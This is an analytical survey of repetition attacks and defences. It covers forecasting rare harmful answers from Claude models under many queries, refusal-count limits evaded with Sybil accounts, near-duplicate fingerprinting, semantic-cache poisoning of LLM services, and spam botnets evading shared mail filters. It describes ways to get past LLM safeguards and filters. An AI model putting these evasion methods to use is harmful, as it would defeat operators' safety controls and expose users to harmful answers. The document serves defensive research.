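To study the most dangerous queries, the researchers generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 hazardous chemical and biological substances. In most of the experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer. This takes much less computation than sampling answers repeatedly, but it misses harmful answers that are worded differently. They tested two Claude models and their two base models.

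Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose Q(n) is one in a million at n = 100 and one in 100,000 at n = 1,000. In base 10, −log Q(n) has then fallen from 6 to 5. If it shrinks by the same ratio with every tenfold increase in n, it will be about 4.2 at n = 10,000 and 3.5 at n = 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of roughly one in 15,000 and one in 3,000.

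They fitted this law to the ten highest probabilities in a test set of 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the highest probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all misuse settings, 72% were. The average error was still large, at a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method that fitted one distribution to all the probabilities was off by a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

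In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for keywords that suggested useful harmful information. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether at least one query would have more than a 50% chance of eliciting such an answer. Sampling answers is closer to what an attacker would experience, but a keyword in an answer does not prove that the instructions work.

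All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. That may hold for ordinary use, but an attacker who learns from each refusal will change the mix of queries. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-duplicates, independently generated variants and adaptive attempts produce different success curves. It recommends that researchers choose the numbers of attempts before the test and report success both per attempt and in total. Otherwise they can stop at whichever number makes a defence or an attack look strong.

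### Giving every copy the same answer

An operator can stop an attacker from gaining by repetition if the service always makes the same decision about the same input. The service first normalises the input, for example by removing extra spaces and ignoring capitalisation. It then computes a fingerprint, a short code for finding matching inputs quickly, and repeats any decision it has already made about a matching input. A million copies of a request therefore count as one try, and an attacker with a one-in-a-million chance per try still has only that chance, rather than 63%.

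A fixed random seed would achieve much the same without storing decisions but, unlike storing them, may not work on a language model. Monteuuis and colleagues found that some models give varying answers even at temperature 0, which should remove random choices. Feng and colleagues also treat the answers of deployed models as variable.

An attacker can respond by changing a word, which produces a new fingerprint and another random draw. The operator then has to match altered copies, which is harder and produces false positives. Normalising the text more aggressively helps only to a point, because two texts can have nearly the same words and very different purposes.

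Storing decisions also makes mistakes permanent. Suppose a randomized filter has a 1% chance of missing a spam message each time it checks one. If it stores its first decision on each message, about one in 100 spam messages will always get through. A spammer can find one of these after 100 tries on average and then deliver every copy, whereas a filter that made a new decision each time would block 99% of the copies. Storing decisions is therefore better suited to services that need to prevent a single harmful answer than to those that need to stop bulk mail.

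Goodfellow considers a variant in which no input gets through permanently. When an input repeats, the system returns a random label, which limits an attacker who wants one particular label out of k to a success rate of 1/k. This gives little protection to a spam filter, which has only two labels, and it makes the system useless for honest users who send an input that has been sent before. It also fails against an attacker with a copy of the model, who can prepare a different misclassified input for every query and so never repeat one.

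In chat services, the meaning of a prompt can also depend on the conversation before it. The operator therefore has to include that conversation in the fingerprint, and an attacker can change the fingerprint by changing the conversation instead of the prompt. Many users also ask for a second answer because the first was poor. The service could vary the wording for them while keeping its decision to refuse or answer fixed, but each new answer is another chance for something harmful to appear.

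### Counting refused attempts

Failed attempts leave evidence. An attacker whose prompt works with probability p receives (1 − p)/p refusals on average before the first success. That is 999 refusals if the prompt works once in a thousand tries, and one if it works half the time. A limit on refusals can therefore stop an attacker who relies on rare successes, but it does little against one who already has a prompt that often works.

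Suppose the operator closes an account after ten refusals. If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1 in 1,000, one account gives the attacker about a 1% chance of success, and 100 Sybil accounts raise it to 63%. If p is 10%, one account gives a 65% chance.

Innocent users accumulate refusals too. If a service wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, a heavy user will reach ten refusals after about 1,000 requests. Some users may also be wrongly refused more often than others, such as a Dungeons & Dragons player whose questions about combat keep triggering a safety classifier. The operator could let old refusals expire, but a patient attacker could then spread attempts over a longer time.

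The operator could also count only refusals of the same request. This protects heavy users who ask many unrelated questions, though the service must again recognise reworded requests. If the service also stores and reuses its decisions, an exact copy of a refused prompt gives the attacker no further chance, so the operator can leave it out of the count and avoid penalising users who just pressed the button again.

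## Recognising repeated and near-identical inputs

A service that stores earlier inputs can stop an attacker from using the same mistake twice. For example, in what Goodfellow calls the memorisation defence, the service abstains from judging whenever a stored input is submitted again.

Suppose a spammer sends a million messages to a filter that misses one in 1,000 and abstains on repeats. If the spammer finds a mistake and repeats it, only one copy arrives. Sending a million different messages works better, but only about 1,000 arrive, as with unrelated spam. On average, the error rate under attack therefore never exceeds the ordinary error rate, however long the attack lasts. With a fixed model, the error rate approaches 100% as the attack continues, because the spammer can keep repeating one mistake. A fixed filter would have to miss only about one message in 500 million to hold this spammer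 to 1,000 deliveries.

When the filter abstains, the operator still has to decide where to put the messages. Goodfellow suggests treating them as spam, which works if only attackers send repeated queries. But if a million newsletter subscribers each query the filter about their copy, one copy reaches an inbox and 999,999 go to spam. Delivering the repeats instead would let a spammer's copies through.

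Goodfellow acknowledges that the defence can detect a repeated input but does not provide its correct label, and he suggests requesting the true label for suspicious inputs. For bulk mail this could take little work, since one person could check a single copy and the label would apply to all of them. He also expects attackers to add small variations and defenders to respond with approximate matching. How well that works depends on which edits the matching method can tolerate.

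### Exact copies

The simplest fingerprint is a checksum of the whole input, and the operator stores only the checksum. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the avalanche effect in cryptographic checksums, where changing a single bit of the input should flip each bit of the checksum with a probability of 50%. False matches are therefore practically impossible, but an input with one extra space no longer matches the original.

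Normalising the text first does not help much against spammers, who routinely write from a template and add random content to each message (Oliver, Forman and Cheng, 2014, *Using Randomization to Attack Similarity Digests*). The random content is also a problem for networks of mail servers that share checksums of bulk mail. Exact matching works better on people who have no reason to vary the text, such as strangers pasting the same prompt from a forum.

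### Word shingles and MinHash

*Finding Similar Items*, a chapter in a data-mining textbook, treats the search for similar texts as a search for sets that overlap. A program splits each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of, for example, three words. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number that appear in either.

A message of 100 different words has 98 three-word shingles. Changing one word in the middle replaces three of them, so the two versions share 95 of their 101 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.94. Four well-separated changes lower the similarity to 0.78, and 17 lower it to 0.32. Each change has a larger effect in a short message. One change in the middle of a ten-word message lowers the similarity to 0.45.

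MinHash replaces each text's set of shingles with a short list of numbers. A hash function assigns each shingle an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each text. Every shingle in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number. The minimums match if the shingle with the smallest number appears in both texts, so the probability of a match is the texts' Jaccard similarity, s. Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives a list of 100 numbers for each text. The share of positions where the two lists match estimates s, with a standard error of 0.04 when s is 0.8.

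To avoid comparing a new message with every stored list, the program divides each list into b bands of r numbers and looks up whole bands. (Here r is the length of a band, not an error rate.) Two texts match if at least one band is identical. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) derives the probability in three steps. All r numbers in a band agree with probability s^r, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of a match is therefore

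1 − (1 − s^r)^b

For two texts with a similarity of 0.8, compared using 20 bands of five numbers each, any given band matches with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. The chance that none of the 20 match is 0.67^20, or about 0.04%, so the texts match in at least one band 99.96% of the time. At a similarity of 0.3, a given band matches only 0.24% of the time, and at least one of the 20 matches about 5% of the time.

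*SomaliWeb v1* (2026) and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) use other settings to remove duplicates from collections of text. The first uses 16 bands of four and the second 14 bands of eight. The formula gives these chances of a match:

| Similarity | 16 bands of 4 | 20 bands of 5 | 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 47% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 97% | 56% |
| 0.8 | 99.98% | 99.96% | 92% |
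| 0.9 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 99.96% |

Longer bands produce fewer false matches but miss more variants. Suppose an honest message has a similarity of 0.3 to 10,000 stored messages because they all contain the same legal notice. It matches about 475 of them with 20 bands of five, and about nine with 14 bands of eight. But the second setting misses about 8% of variants with a similarity of 0.8, compared with about 0.04% for the first.

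A second check removes most of the false matches by computing the exact Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and discarding pairs below a threshold. *SomaliWeb v1* and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) both describe this check, with thresholds of 0.80 and 0.95 respectively. It requires the texts or their shingles as well as the MinHash lists, and it cannot recover a variant that matched no band.

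A large campaign gives the operator more chances to catch each copy. Suppose every copy combines a fixed template with its own random filler, and any two copies have a similarity of 0.5. With 20 bands of five, a new copy has a 47% chance of matching one particular earlier copy. As more copies accumulate, the chance that a new copy matches at least one of them approaches 94%. The other 6% go unmatched because their filler affects every band.

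According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the method fails completely when a text is paraphrased or translated, or when a short text is placed inside a much longer one. A 50-word advertisement padded to 1,000 words has a similarity of about 0.05 to the original, although a reader would still see the whole advertisement.

### Similarity digests

A similarity digest is a short code that changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. In SimHash, the program hashes each short piece of a text to a string of bits, then records whether one or zero is more common at each bit position across these strings. A small edit changes only a few of the strings, so most bits of the digest stay the same.

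*Institutional Books* (2026) describes using SimHash on about 1.4 billion paragraphs from digitised books. The program splits each paragraph into nine-character pieces, computes a 128-bit digest from them, and counts two paragraphs as duplicates if their digests differ in at most five bits. To find such pairs quickly, it divides each digest into six bands and looks for digests that share a band. Five differing bits can affect at most five bands, so at least one band must be identical. Unlike banded MinHash, this lookup therefore finds every pair that meets the rule.

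Nilsimsa was an early digest for detecting near-duplicate spam. According to *Improving the Identification of Real-world Malware's DNS Covert Channels* (2025), it slides a five-character window along the text and counts three-character combinations in 256 counters. The digest has one bit per counter, showing whether the count is above average. Comparing two digests gives a score from −128 to 128, where 128 means all bits agree. Oliver and colleagues left Nilsimsa out of their tests because of its high false-positive rate.

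TLSH, from the security company Trend Micro, also counts combinations in a sliding window. For each counter, it stores two bits showing which quarter of the counts that counter falls in, and it adds a header that includes the length of the input. Comparing two hashes gives a distance, so zero is the closest match. *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) notes that TLSH needs at least 50 bytes of input, which rules out many short chat messages.

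Two other digests, ssdeep and sdhash, work differently. ssdeep cuts a file into segments and stores a small code for each, in order. sdhash stores traces of the file's least probable 64-byte sequences. Martín-Pérez, Rodríguez and Breitinger (2021) point out in *Bringing order to approximate matching* that sdhash leaves gaps between the sequences it selects, so two different files can match perfectly.

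Oliver and colleagues, who worked at Trend Micro, tested three of these digests on 500 text and HTML files. At each step, their program tried random changes, such as replacing a word or swapping two lines, and kept the one that lowered the similarity most. It stopped when the digest no longer matched or after 500 steps. The table shows the share of files for which it defeated each digest:

| File size in bytes | ssdeep | sdhash | TLSH |
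|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 20.6% |
| 10,000–20,000 | 100% | 100% | 12.7% |
| 20,000–40,000 | 100% | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| 40,000–80,000 | 100% | 32.9% | 0% |
| Over 80,000 | 96.9% | 0% | 0% |

For files up to 10,000 bytes, ssdeep failed after about seven changes on average and sdhash after about 15. Many of the changes affected only spacing or line length, which a reader would hardly notice. TLSH probably did better because it counts byte combinations wherever they occur, so moving a line changes few of the counts.

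The same researchers collected 911 images that real spammers had altered to avoid detection. In the largest group, 389 images advertising a stock, none of the three digests matched more than 2.8% of the pairs. The spammers had combined several changes, such as different dimensions, fonts and backgrounds. TLSH's good results on random text edits are therefore weak evidence that it resists deliberate evasion. *A Practical Attack on the TLSH Similarity Digest Scheme* (Fuchs, Nagy and Buttyán, 2023) later described an attack aimed specifically at TLSH.

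Jakobs, Mahr and colleagues (2025), in *Bytewise approximate matching*, compared ssdeep, sdhash, TLSH and a fourth digest on executable files and found their performance generally unsatisfactory. Unrelated programs sometimes matched because they contained the same embedded resources, and related programs sometimes did not match. The researchers recommend using digests only as an aid. They also found bugs in the standard software for sdhash and the fourth digest, and it is unclear how much these bugs affected earlier studies.

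*Signature Knowledge Shielding* (2026) reports that five tools needed an average of about 1,400 queries to probe an unprotected antivirus scanner. Exact matching raised the average to about 12,000, sdhash to 11,200 and ssdeep to 10,900, but TLSH raised it only to 1,600. When the scan randomly shifted where it divided each file, the average fell to about 4,800 for ssdeep and about 9,400 for sdhash. TLSH held up best against random text edits but was the least useful here, so operators need to test a digest on their own traffic.

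### Learned embeddings

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The operator stores the vectors and compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A paraphrase can therefore match the original even if the two share no shingles.

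Paraphrasing does weaken embeddings somewhat. *PTEB* (2025) used a language model to rewrite the texts in standard benchmarks before embedding models processed them. Average scores fell on 18 of 20 datasets. On some datasets of short texts, many models lost three to six percentage points, possibly because each word has more influence on the vector of a short text. These scores measure performance on tasks such as classification, so they do not directly show what share of paraphrased copies a detector would miss. Still, the drop is small compared with the effect of paraphrasing on shingles.

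Embeddings have more trouble separating texts that are similar but not equivalent. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, used 63,796 real prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chat models. They counted two prompts as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.90, and found that the same answer would not serve both prompts in 84.2% of matches. An added condition can change what a question requires while barely changing its embedding. If two prompts that can share an answer are less similar than two that cannot, no threshold can accept the first pair and reject the second.

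The 84.2% figure shows that prompts with high cosine similarity often share little more than a topic. A rule that treated such matches as repetition would link many users who had asked different questions. The figure is not a false-positive rate for detecting campaigns, however, because two prompts can serve the same purpose and still need different answers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that a code that stays the same when the wording changes cannot also have the avalanche effect, which makes false matches hard to create. An attacker can therefore look for a text with a different meaning that still matches.

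### Repetition without an attacker

Newsletters, receipts, popular questions and class assignments all produce matching inputs. If 30 students paste the same homework question into a chat service on the same evening, the operator sees the same text from 30 accounts within a few hours. A small coordinated campaign could produce the same pattern.

Near-duplicates are common among ordinary web pages. About 18% of the 1,077,804 documents in *SomaliWeb v1* belonged to a group of near-duplicates, and keeping one document from each group removed 113,896 documents (10.6%). The share on a mail or chat service will be different, but even a much lower share would produce many matches between innocent inputs.

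Suppose a service receives a million prompts in a day, including 1,000 from a campaign. If all the campaign prompts and 10% of the others match earlier ones, the operator gets about 101,000 matches, of which only 1% come from the campaign. A better matching algorithm wouldn't solve this, because the innocent prompts that match really are repeats.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove a related bound for services that reuse answers. If a rule matches a share h of all queries, but the stored answer is right for only a share v of all queries, at least 1 − v/h of the matches are wrong. By the same arithmetic, if attack campaigns make up 2% of traffic and a detection rule flags 10%, at least 80% of the flagged inputs are not part of a campaign.

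Matching also fails to distinguish a genuine receipt from a fake one that copies it and changes only the payment link. The two may have a higher Jaccard similarity than two genuine receipts with different names, items and prices. They are not near-duplicates in the sense used here, because the changed link gives the fake a different purpose.

A match is evidence of high volume. A decision about the matched text will affect many messages or users, which is a good reason to check it early. But a match isn't evidence of malice, so the operator needs other evidence to decide whether the repetition is an attack, such as what the text asks for, where the link leads or how the accounts behave.

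### Reusing stored answers

To save computing time, some chat services store each answer with an embedding of its prompt. When a new prompt's embedding is similar enough to a stored one, the service returns the stored answer without running the model. Zhang, Yao and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba offer this technique, called semantic caching, on their cloud platforms.

Reusing stored answers makes errors correlated, just as a fixed filter that misjudges one message misjudges every identical copy. If the first stored answer to a popular question is bad, everyone who asks that question gets it. An attacker can cause this deliberately through cache poisoning, which means getting the service to store a bad answer to a prompt that resembles a common question, so that later users who ask that question receive it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report that their attack made the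 service return the attacker's stored answer in 86% of cases.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested three types of cache poisoning, with about 800 stored prompts for each. Without a defence, 30.0%, 80.2% and 91.6% of the prompts led to a bad answer for a later user. A similarity threshold high enough to reject 5% of valid matches blocked 96% of the crudest type but only 24% and 37% of the other two, whose text was more natural. Asking a language model to judge each match blocked at least 69.5% of every type, but took 4.4 seconds per match, which defeats much of the purpose of a cache.

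*LaCache* (2026) proposes a faster check that generates the beginning of a fresh answer and compares it with the stored one. In tests by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, the check blocked every attack of the crudest type but fewer than 40% of the others, because a wrong answer can begin with nearly the same words as a right one.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose a defence based on the structure of poisoned prompts, which contain a version of the common question plus extra text that steers the answer. The defence deletes parts of the stored prompt and checks whether the remainder is closer to the new user's question. It then checks whether the deleted part influenced the stored answer, so that a harmless phrase such as "please answer briefly" does not count as an attack. The defence reduced the attack success rates to 0.6%, 2.6% and 1.4%, while rejecting about 5% of valid matches and adding about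 0.02 milliseconds per match.

On the LMArena prompts, the defence rejected 30.6% of all matches, most of which were invalid. It was less effective against an attacker who knew both the later user's question and how the defence worked, but it still reduced that attacker's success rate from 58.7% to 8.7%.

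## Spam campaigns against shared mail filters

A mail provider usually runs one filter for many users, so a wording that gets past it can reach every mailbox behind it. But the provider also sees every copy, and operators of separate mail systems can pool their observations. Researchers have studied both effects from inside the networks that send spam.

### From template to inbox

Storm was a botnet, a network of computers that an operator controls through malware without their owners' knowledge. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes how it sent a spam campaign. A few master servers issued instructions, infected machines that others could reach over the internet relayed them, and the remaining infected machines, the workers, sent the mail. Each worker received one or more templates, a list of addresses, and "dictionaries" of interchangeable phrases such as subject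 lines.

A spam template is a form letter with gaps. Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues, in *Botnet Judo* (2010), distinguish two main kinds of filler: random characters, used where nobody reads closely, such as in a message's identification number, and phrases from a list, used where the text has to make sense. One Storm template took a headline about Facebook and the FBI from one list and a web address from another. With ten subject lines, ten headlines and ten addresses, a template can produce 1,000 different but nearly identical messages.

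Each worker bot in the Storm botnet wrote a unique message for each address, tried to deliver it and reported to the operator whether the receiving server had accepted it. The bot could not report which folder the message went to. Hotmail refused most of Storm's messages outright, while Gmail accepted many and then filed them as junk. A spammer needs test mailboxes with the provider to see where accepted messages end up.

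Defenders could also exploit these reports. *Master of Puppets* (2015), a study of the software that controlled Cutwail, another large botnet, mentions a proposal that mail servers send false replies to bots they have detected. The operator would then delete working addresses from the list.

### Why spam needs volume

Kanich and colleagues ran eight of Storm's relay machines themselves. They changed the links in passing templates so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. They also added their own test mailboxes to the address lists. One of the campaigns advertised an online pharmacy:

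| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | One per how many messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to workers | 347,590,389 | 1 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 4 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 33,000 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 12.4 million |

The researchers counted a click on "checkout" as a sale, but the site then showed an error page, so they could not check whether the buyer would have paid. The 28 sales came to $2,731.88, or about $7.86 per million messages. At that sales rate, a campaign of 1,000 messages would have a 0.008% chance of making one sale.

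Spammers who rented a botnet paid a little under $80 per million messages, roughly ten times what these orders would have brought in. The pharmacy would probably also have kept about half of the revenue. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves, without paying a rental fee. They estimate that the researchers' relays handled about 1.5% of the botnet, which would put the whole campaign's revenue at about $9,500 per active day. This estimate is rough because, with only 28 orders, chance alone means the true average could be from about 19 to 40. The researchers also warn against applying their rates to other spam.

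Filters were a major reason for the poor returns. In the test mailboxes, about one pharmacy message in 14,600 reached the inbox at Gmail and one in 58,000 at Yahoo, while none did at Hotmail. About 3.2% of the targeted addresses were at gmail.com, which comes to 11 million messages. At the measured rate, about 750 of them would have reached an inbox, whereas millions could have with wording that Gmail's filter always accepted.

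### One wording for a whole campaign

Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), studied how a spammer might find wording that gets a message past a filter. The filters they attacked give every word a weight, positive if the word points to spam and negative if it points to legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total exceeds a threshold. In a good-word attack, the spammer leaves the advertisement unchanged and adds words with negative weights until the total no longer exceeds the threshold.

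They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. A naive Bayes filter derives each weight separately, from how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. A maximum entropy filter sets all the weights together so as to separate the two kinds of mail. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets:

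| How the spammer chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing public texts with known spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Testing until enough good words turned up | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Testing for the strongest good words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Random dictionary words had the opposite effect and made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers already used so many of them.

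At the same false-positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the naive Bayes filter. But a spammer who could send test messages needed to add only about a third as many words to get past it as to get past the naive Bayes filter. This supports Goodfellow's view, against Gilmer and colleagues, that a lower error rate on ordinary inputs does not necessarily make a classifier safer.

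The list of words found with almost 69,000 test messages works for many advertisements and for every mailbox behind the filter, though so many tests would be absurd for delivering just one advertisement. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable if they get 10 million e-mails through, whereas 10,000 might be too many against a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. A separate filter for each user would therefore make the search much less worthwhile. The researchers trained shared filters because each Hotmail user had labelled too few messages for a personal one, and a real provider may face the same problem.

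Both filters wrongly blocked 10% of mail labelled legitimate, partly because users had labelled some messages incorrectly. A real provider would want a much lower rate, which would probably make the attack easier. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable. Retraining on mail that included the disguised spam restored nearly all the lost protection, because words that spammers overuse stop counting as signs of legitimate mail.

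### Counting copies across mail servers

The Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) lets mail systems find out how many people received the same advertisement, which a recipient cannot tell from one copy. According to Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouses*, it has been in use since the winter of 2000–01. A participating mail system computes several fingerprints of each message and sends them to a DCC server, which replies with the total number of recipients that participants have reported for each fingerprint. The mail system can reject the message if a total exceeds its own threshold and the sender is not on its list of permitted bulk senders.

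The main fingerprints are "fuzzy", meaning they ignore some of the personal details and filler that vary between copies. Rhyolite Software has changed them several times as spam has changed. The server receives only fingerprints and, according to Rhyolite Software, cannot reconstruct the text from them, so competing companies can share evidence without sharing their users' mail.

If a spammer sends a million copies of a message and 2% go to participating mail systems, the count reaches a threshold of 50 after about 2,500 copies. The network can then recognise the rest of the campaign, which is more than 99% of the copies. To stay below the threshold, the spammer would need to spread the 20,000 reported copies over at least 400 different fingerprints. A template makes this easy unless the fuzzy fingerprints ignore the parts that vary. Very short messages escape detection more easily because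 DCC cannot compute fuzzy fingerprints for them.

A high count shows that a message is bulk mail, which includes newsletters that people asked for. Rhyolite Software's *Distributed Checksum Clearinghouse (DCC) Frequently Answered Questions* says that users who complain of false positives are probably not seeing any and should add the sender to their whitelist. It gives the example of internet providers that have sent millions of automatic replies to people who reported spam. DCC correctly counts those replies as bulk.

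Rhyolite Software defines a false positive more narrowly, as a message that DCC marks as bulk when it isn't. This can happen if a recipient reports the message as having arrived many times, or if different messages share a fuzzy fingerprint. Under this definition, a newsletter correctly marked as bulk and then blocked is not a false positive, though the recipient still loses legitimate mail. How often this happens depends mostly on how complete each list of permitted senders is, so DCC has no single false-positive rate.

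Rhyolite Software also gives an example of how to estimate the detection rate. If 80% of all mail is spam and DCC flags 70% of all mail as spam, it has detected 88% of the spam. The figures are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that everything DCC flags is spam. If the flagged mail included newsletters amounting to 5% of all mail, the detection rate would be 81%.

Vipul's Razor, another shared network, relies on users to report messages as spam. Their reports add human judgement to what would otherwise be a simple count, but someone has to receive and report the spam first. Egressif's guide to spam filtering says that Razor returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each part of a message. The guide recommends using Razor and DCC only as contributions to an overall score, because neither can distinguish wanted bulk mail from unwanted. According to Apache's undated wiki page *DCC*,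 DCC caught somewhat more spam than Razor at the time because of its fuzzy fingerprints.

Dishonest users of a shared filter can submit false reports, including mass votes that spam is "not spam". A spammer can also flood a DCC server with requests, which is why the public servers delay and eventually ignore clients that send too many. If no server answers, the mail system delivers the message, so an outage lets some spam through but doesn't hold up legitimate mail.

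### Inferring the template

Pitsillidis and colleagues say that spammers adopted template languages to get around networks that share fingerprints. Their system, Judo, uses the templates to identify spam. It runs infected machines in a closed environment, captures the spam they try to send and works out the template from it.

Judo first looks for anchors, which are strings of at least six characters that appear in every captured message in the same order. It then examines the text between them. If this text seems to come from a dictionary, the filter matches only the phrases found in the captured messages. Otherwise, it matches any characters of the same type, such as letters or digits. The result is a regular expression, a kind of search pattern that most spam filters can already use.

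The difficult part is deciding whether Judo has seen the whole dictionary. Let f be the share of messages containing the rarest phrase seen so far, and m the number of messages. If there were another phrase at least as common as that one, the chance of having missed it would be at most

(1 − f/(1 + f))^m

If the rarest phrase appears in 1% of messages, the chance of missing a phrase that rare is 37% after 100 messages and 0.005% after 1,000. Judo requires this chance to be below 1%, so it would accept the list as complete with 1,000 messages. With 100, it would treat the gap as random text, and the filter would be more likely to match legitimate mail.

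The researchers first tested Judo on 10,676 real Storm templates. For templates that advertised a website, filters built from 1,000 sample messages caught every later message, and filters built from 50 missed 0.06% on average. Messages promoting cheap stocks were harder to filter because they were short, contained no link and consisted entirely of phrases from large dictionaries. With 100 samples, Judo produced a usable filter for only 55% of those templates. With 1,000, it produced one for nearly all of them and missed 0.21% of messages on average.

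In a more realistic test, Judo learned from one captured machine and tried to recognise spam from others in the same botnet. It built each filter from 100 messages:

| Botnet | Spam missed when Judo judged it at once | Spam missed when Judo held back 500 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Xarvester | 0.13% | 0% |
| Mega-D | 0.13% | 0% |
| Gheg | 1.13% | 0.89% |
| Rustock | 1.03% | 0.78% |

Delay helps because most misses occur before the filter for a new template is ready. For the same reason, building each filter from 500 messages instead of 100 raised the miss rate, to as much as 3.56%. A commercial filtering appliance at the researchers' university caught only 7.5% of a sample of Gheg's spam. These messages were in German and linked to a Google service, so the appliance could not rely on a suspicious web address.

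To measure false positives, Pitsillidis and colleagues ran the filters on just over a million legitimate messages, comparing only subject lines and bodies. Most filters matched none of them. Filters for one set of Rustock messages matched up to 0.01% on average, depending on the collection, and the worst filter for Storm's stock messages, built from ten samples, matched 0.4%. Checking more header lines eliminated the false positives for the stock messages and reduced the worst rate for Rustock to 0.008%.

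These rates are very low, but about 97% of the legitimate mail came from the GNU software project's mailing lists and the archive of the energy company Enron. The test is therefore less informative about shop receipts and delivery notices, which, like spam, come from templates. One Mega-D campaign used subject lines such as "Re: Order status". If spammers copied a shop's receipt, a filter that treated the link as random text could also block the shop's real receipts.

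The captured Rustock machines each sent 194 messages a minute, so one machine could supply 100 samples in about 30 seconds. In Boing Boing's *Fighting spam with captured botnet hosts* (2010), Michael O'Reirdan, chairman of an industry group against mail abuse, warns that even a one-minute delay leaves time for a substantial campaign. At Rustock's rate, 10,000 machines would send almost two million messages in that minute. But Storm's pharmacy campaign used only nine templates for nearly 350 million messages, an average of about 39 million per template. A filter deployed after the first two million messages from a template would still be in place before the other 95% were sent.

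Judo's filters catch spam only from botnets it has captured. Spammers could also give each infected machine a template with its own distinctive features, so that a filter learned from one machine would not match spam from the others. Pitsillidis and colleagues concede that this could take spammers little effort and be hard to counter.

### When every message has its own wording

In 2010, Pitsillidis and colleagues thought that the need for sales pitches to be roughly grammatical limited how much spammers could vary a message. Language models weaken this limit because they can express the same offer in a great many grammatical ways. Lowd and Meek had already noted in 2005 that a filter might look for lists of unrelated good words, and that a spammer could then use a language model to turn the words into sentences.

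If every message had its own wording, Judo would have little shared text to build a filter from. The only anchor left might be the start of a web address, "http://", which is long enough to qualify but appears in plenty of legitimate mail, so a filter built around it would be too broad to use. DCC would receive a different fingerprint for each message, so none would reach a high count.

A spammer can send the same text to many recipients and still stay below a shared filter's threshold. With 1,000 wordings and 1,000 copies of each, participating mail systems in the earlier DCC example would receive about 20 copies of each wording, well below the threshold of 50. A provider that hosted 30% of the recipients would receive about 300 copies of each. Rewriting therefore hides a campaign better from small mail systems, even when they share counts, than from a very large provider.

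Fewer wordings also cost less. A 100-word message is about 130 tokens, the units of text that language models process. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, writing a million separate messages would cost $13, while writing 1,000 would cost about a cent. If the pharmacy kept half of the revenue, Storm's operators earned about $4 per million messages, so separate wording would pay only if it raised sales more than fourfold. That might be possible when a filter blocks nearly everything, as Gmail's did.

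However, a spammer who rewords a message that got past the filter cannot assume that every paraphrase will get through too, because the filter may classify each one differently.

Embeddings can match paraphrases that share few phrases, but they also match innocent messages on the same subject. Filters can instead look for features that the spammer cannot change by rewriting the text.

### What rewriting leaves unchanged

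Most advertisements need a link, which filters can block. Pitsillidis and colleagues cite a study in which web domains from Storm's templates appeared on a blocklist after 18 minutes on average. Blocking a link can help even after the mail has arrived. In the pharmacy campaign, only about 10% of visitors clicked immediately, and another 10% took between a week and a month.

Spammers can register new domains, though, and one Mega-D template rotated through five. Gheg's spammers hid their destination behind google.com and groups.yahoo.com, which a filter can't block without losing much legitimate mail. A filter operator can follow such a link to its destination, but automated visits are noticeable. Kanich and colleagues identified many of the programs that inspected their pharmacy site because the programs didn't load images or opened links from several different messages. A spammer could use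 the same clues to show those programs a harmless page.

The payment route is further from the text and probably harder to replace. A shop can change its domain and advertisements in minutes, but it still needs someone to process its customers' payments. Kanich and colleagues believe the pharmacy belonged to an affiliate programme, in which a shop pays commission to people who bring in customers. Many differently worded campaigns could then lead to one shop and one payment processor.

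A mail filter cannot detect that connection from the message alone. Somebody has to follow the link and, in most cases, place an order, so payment evidence is more useful for shutting down a business than for sorting incoming mail. Payment evidence also misses campaigns that sell nothing. Stock spam makes money by moving a share price, and two of the three campaigns in *Spamalytics* tried to install Storm's malware. In those two, 541 computers ran the harmless program that the researchers had substituted for the malware.

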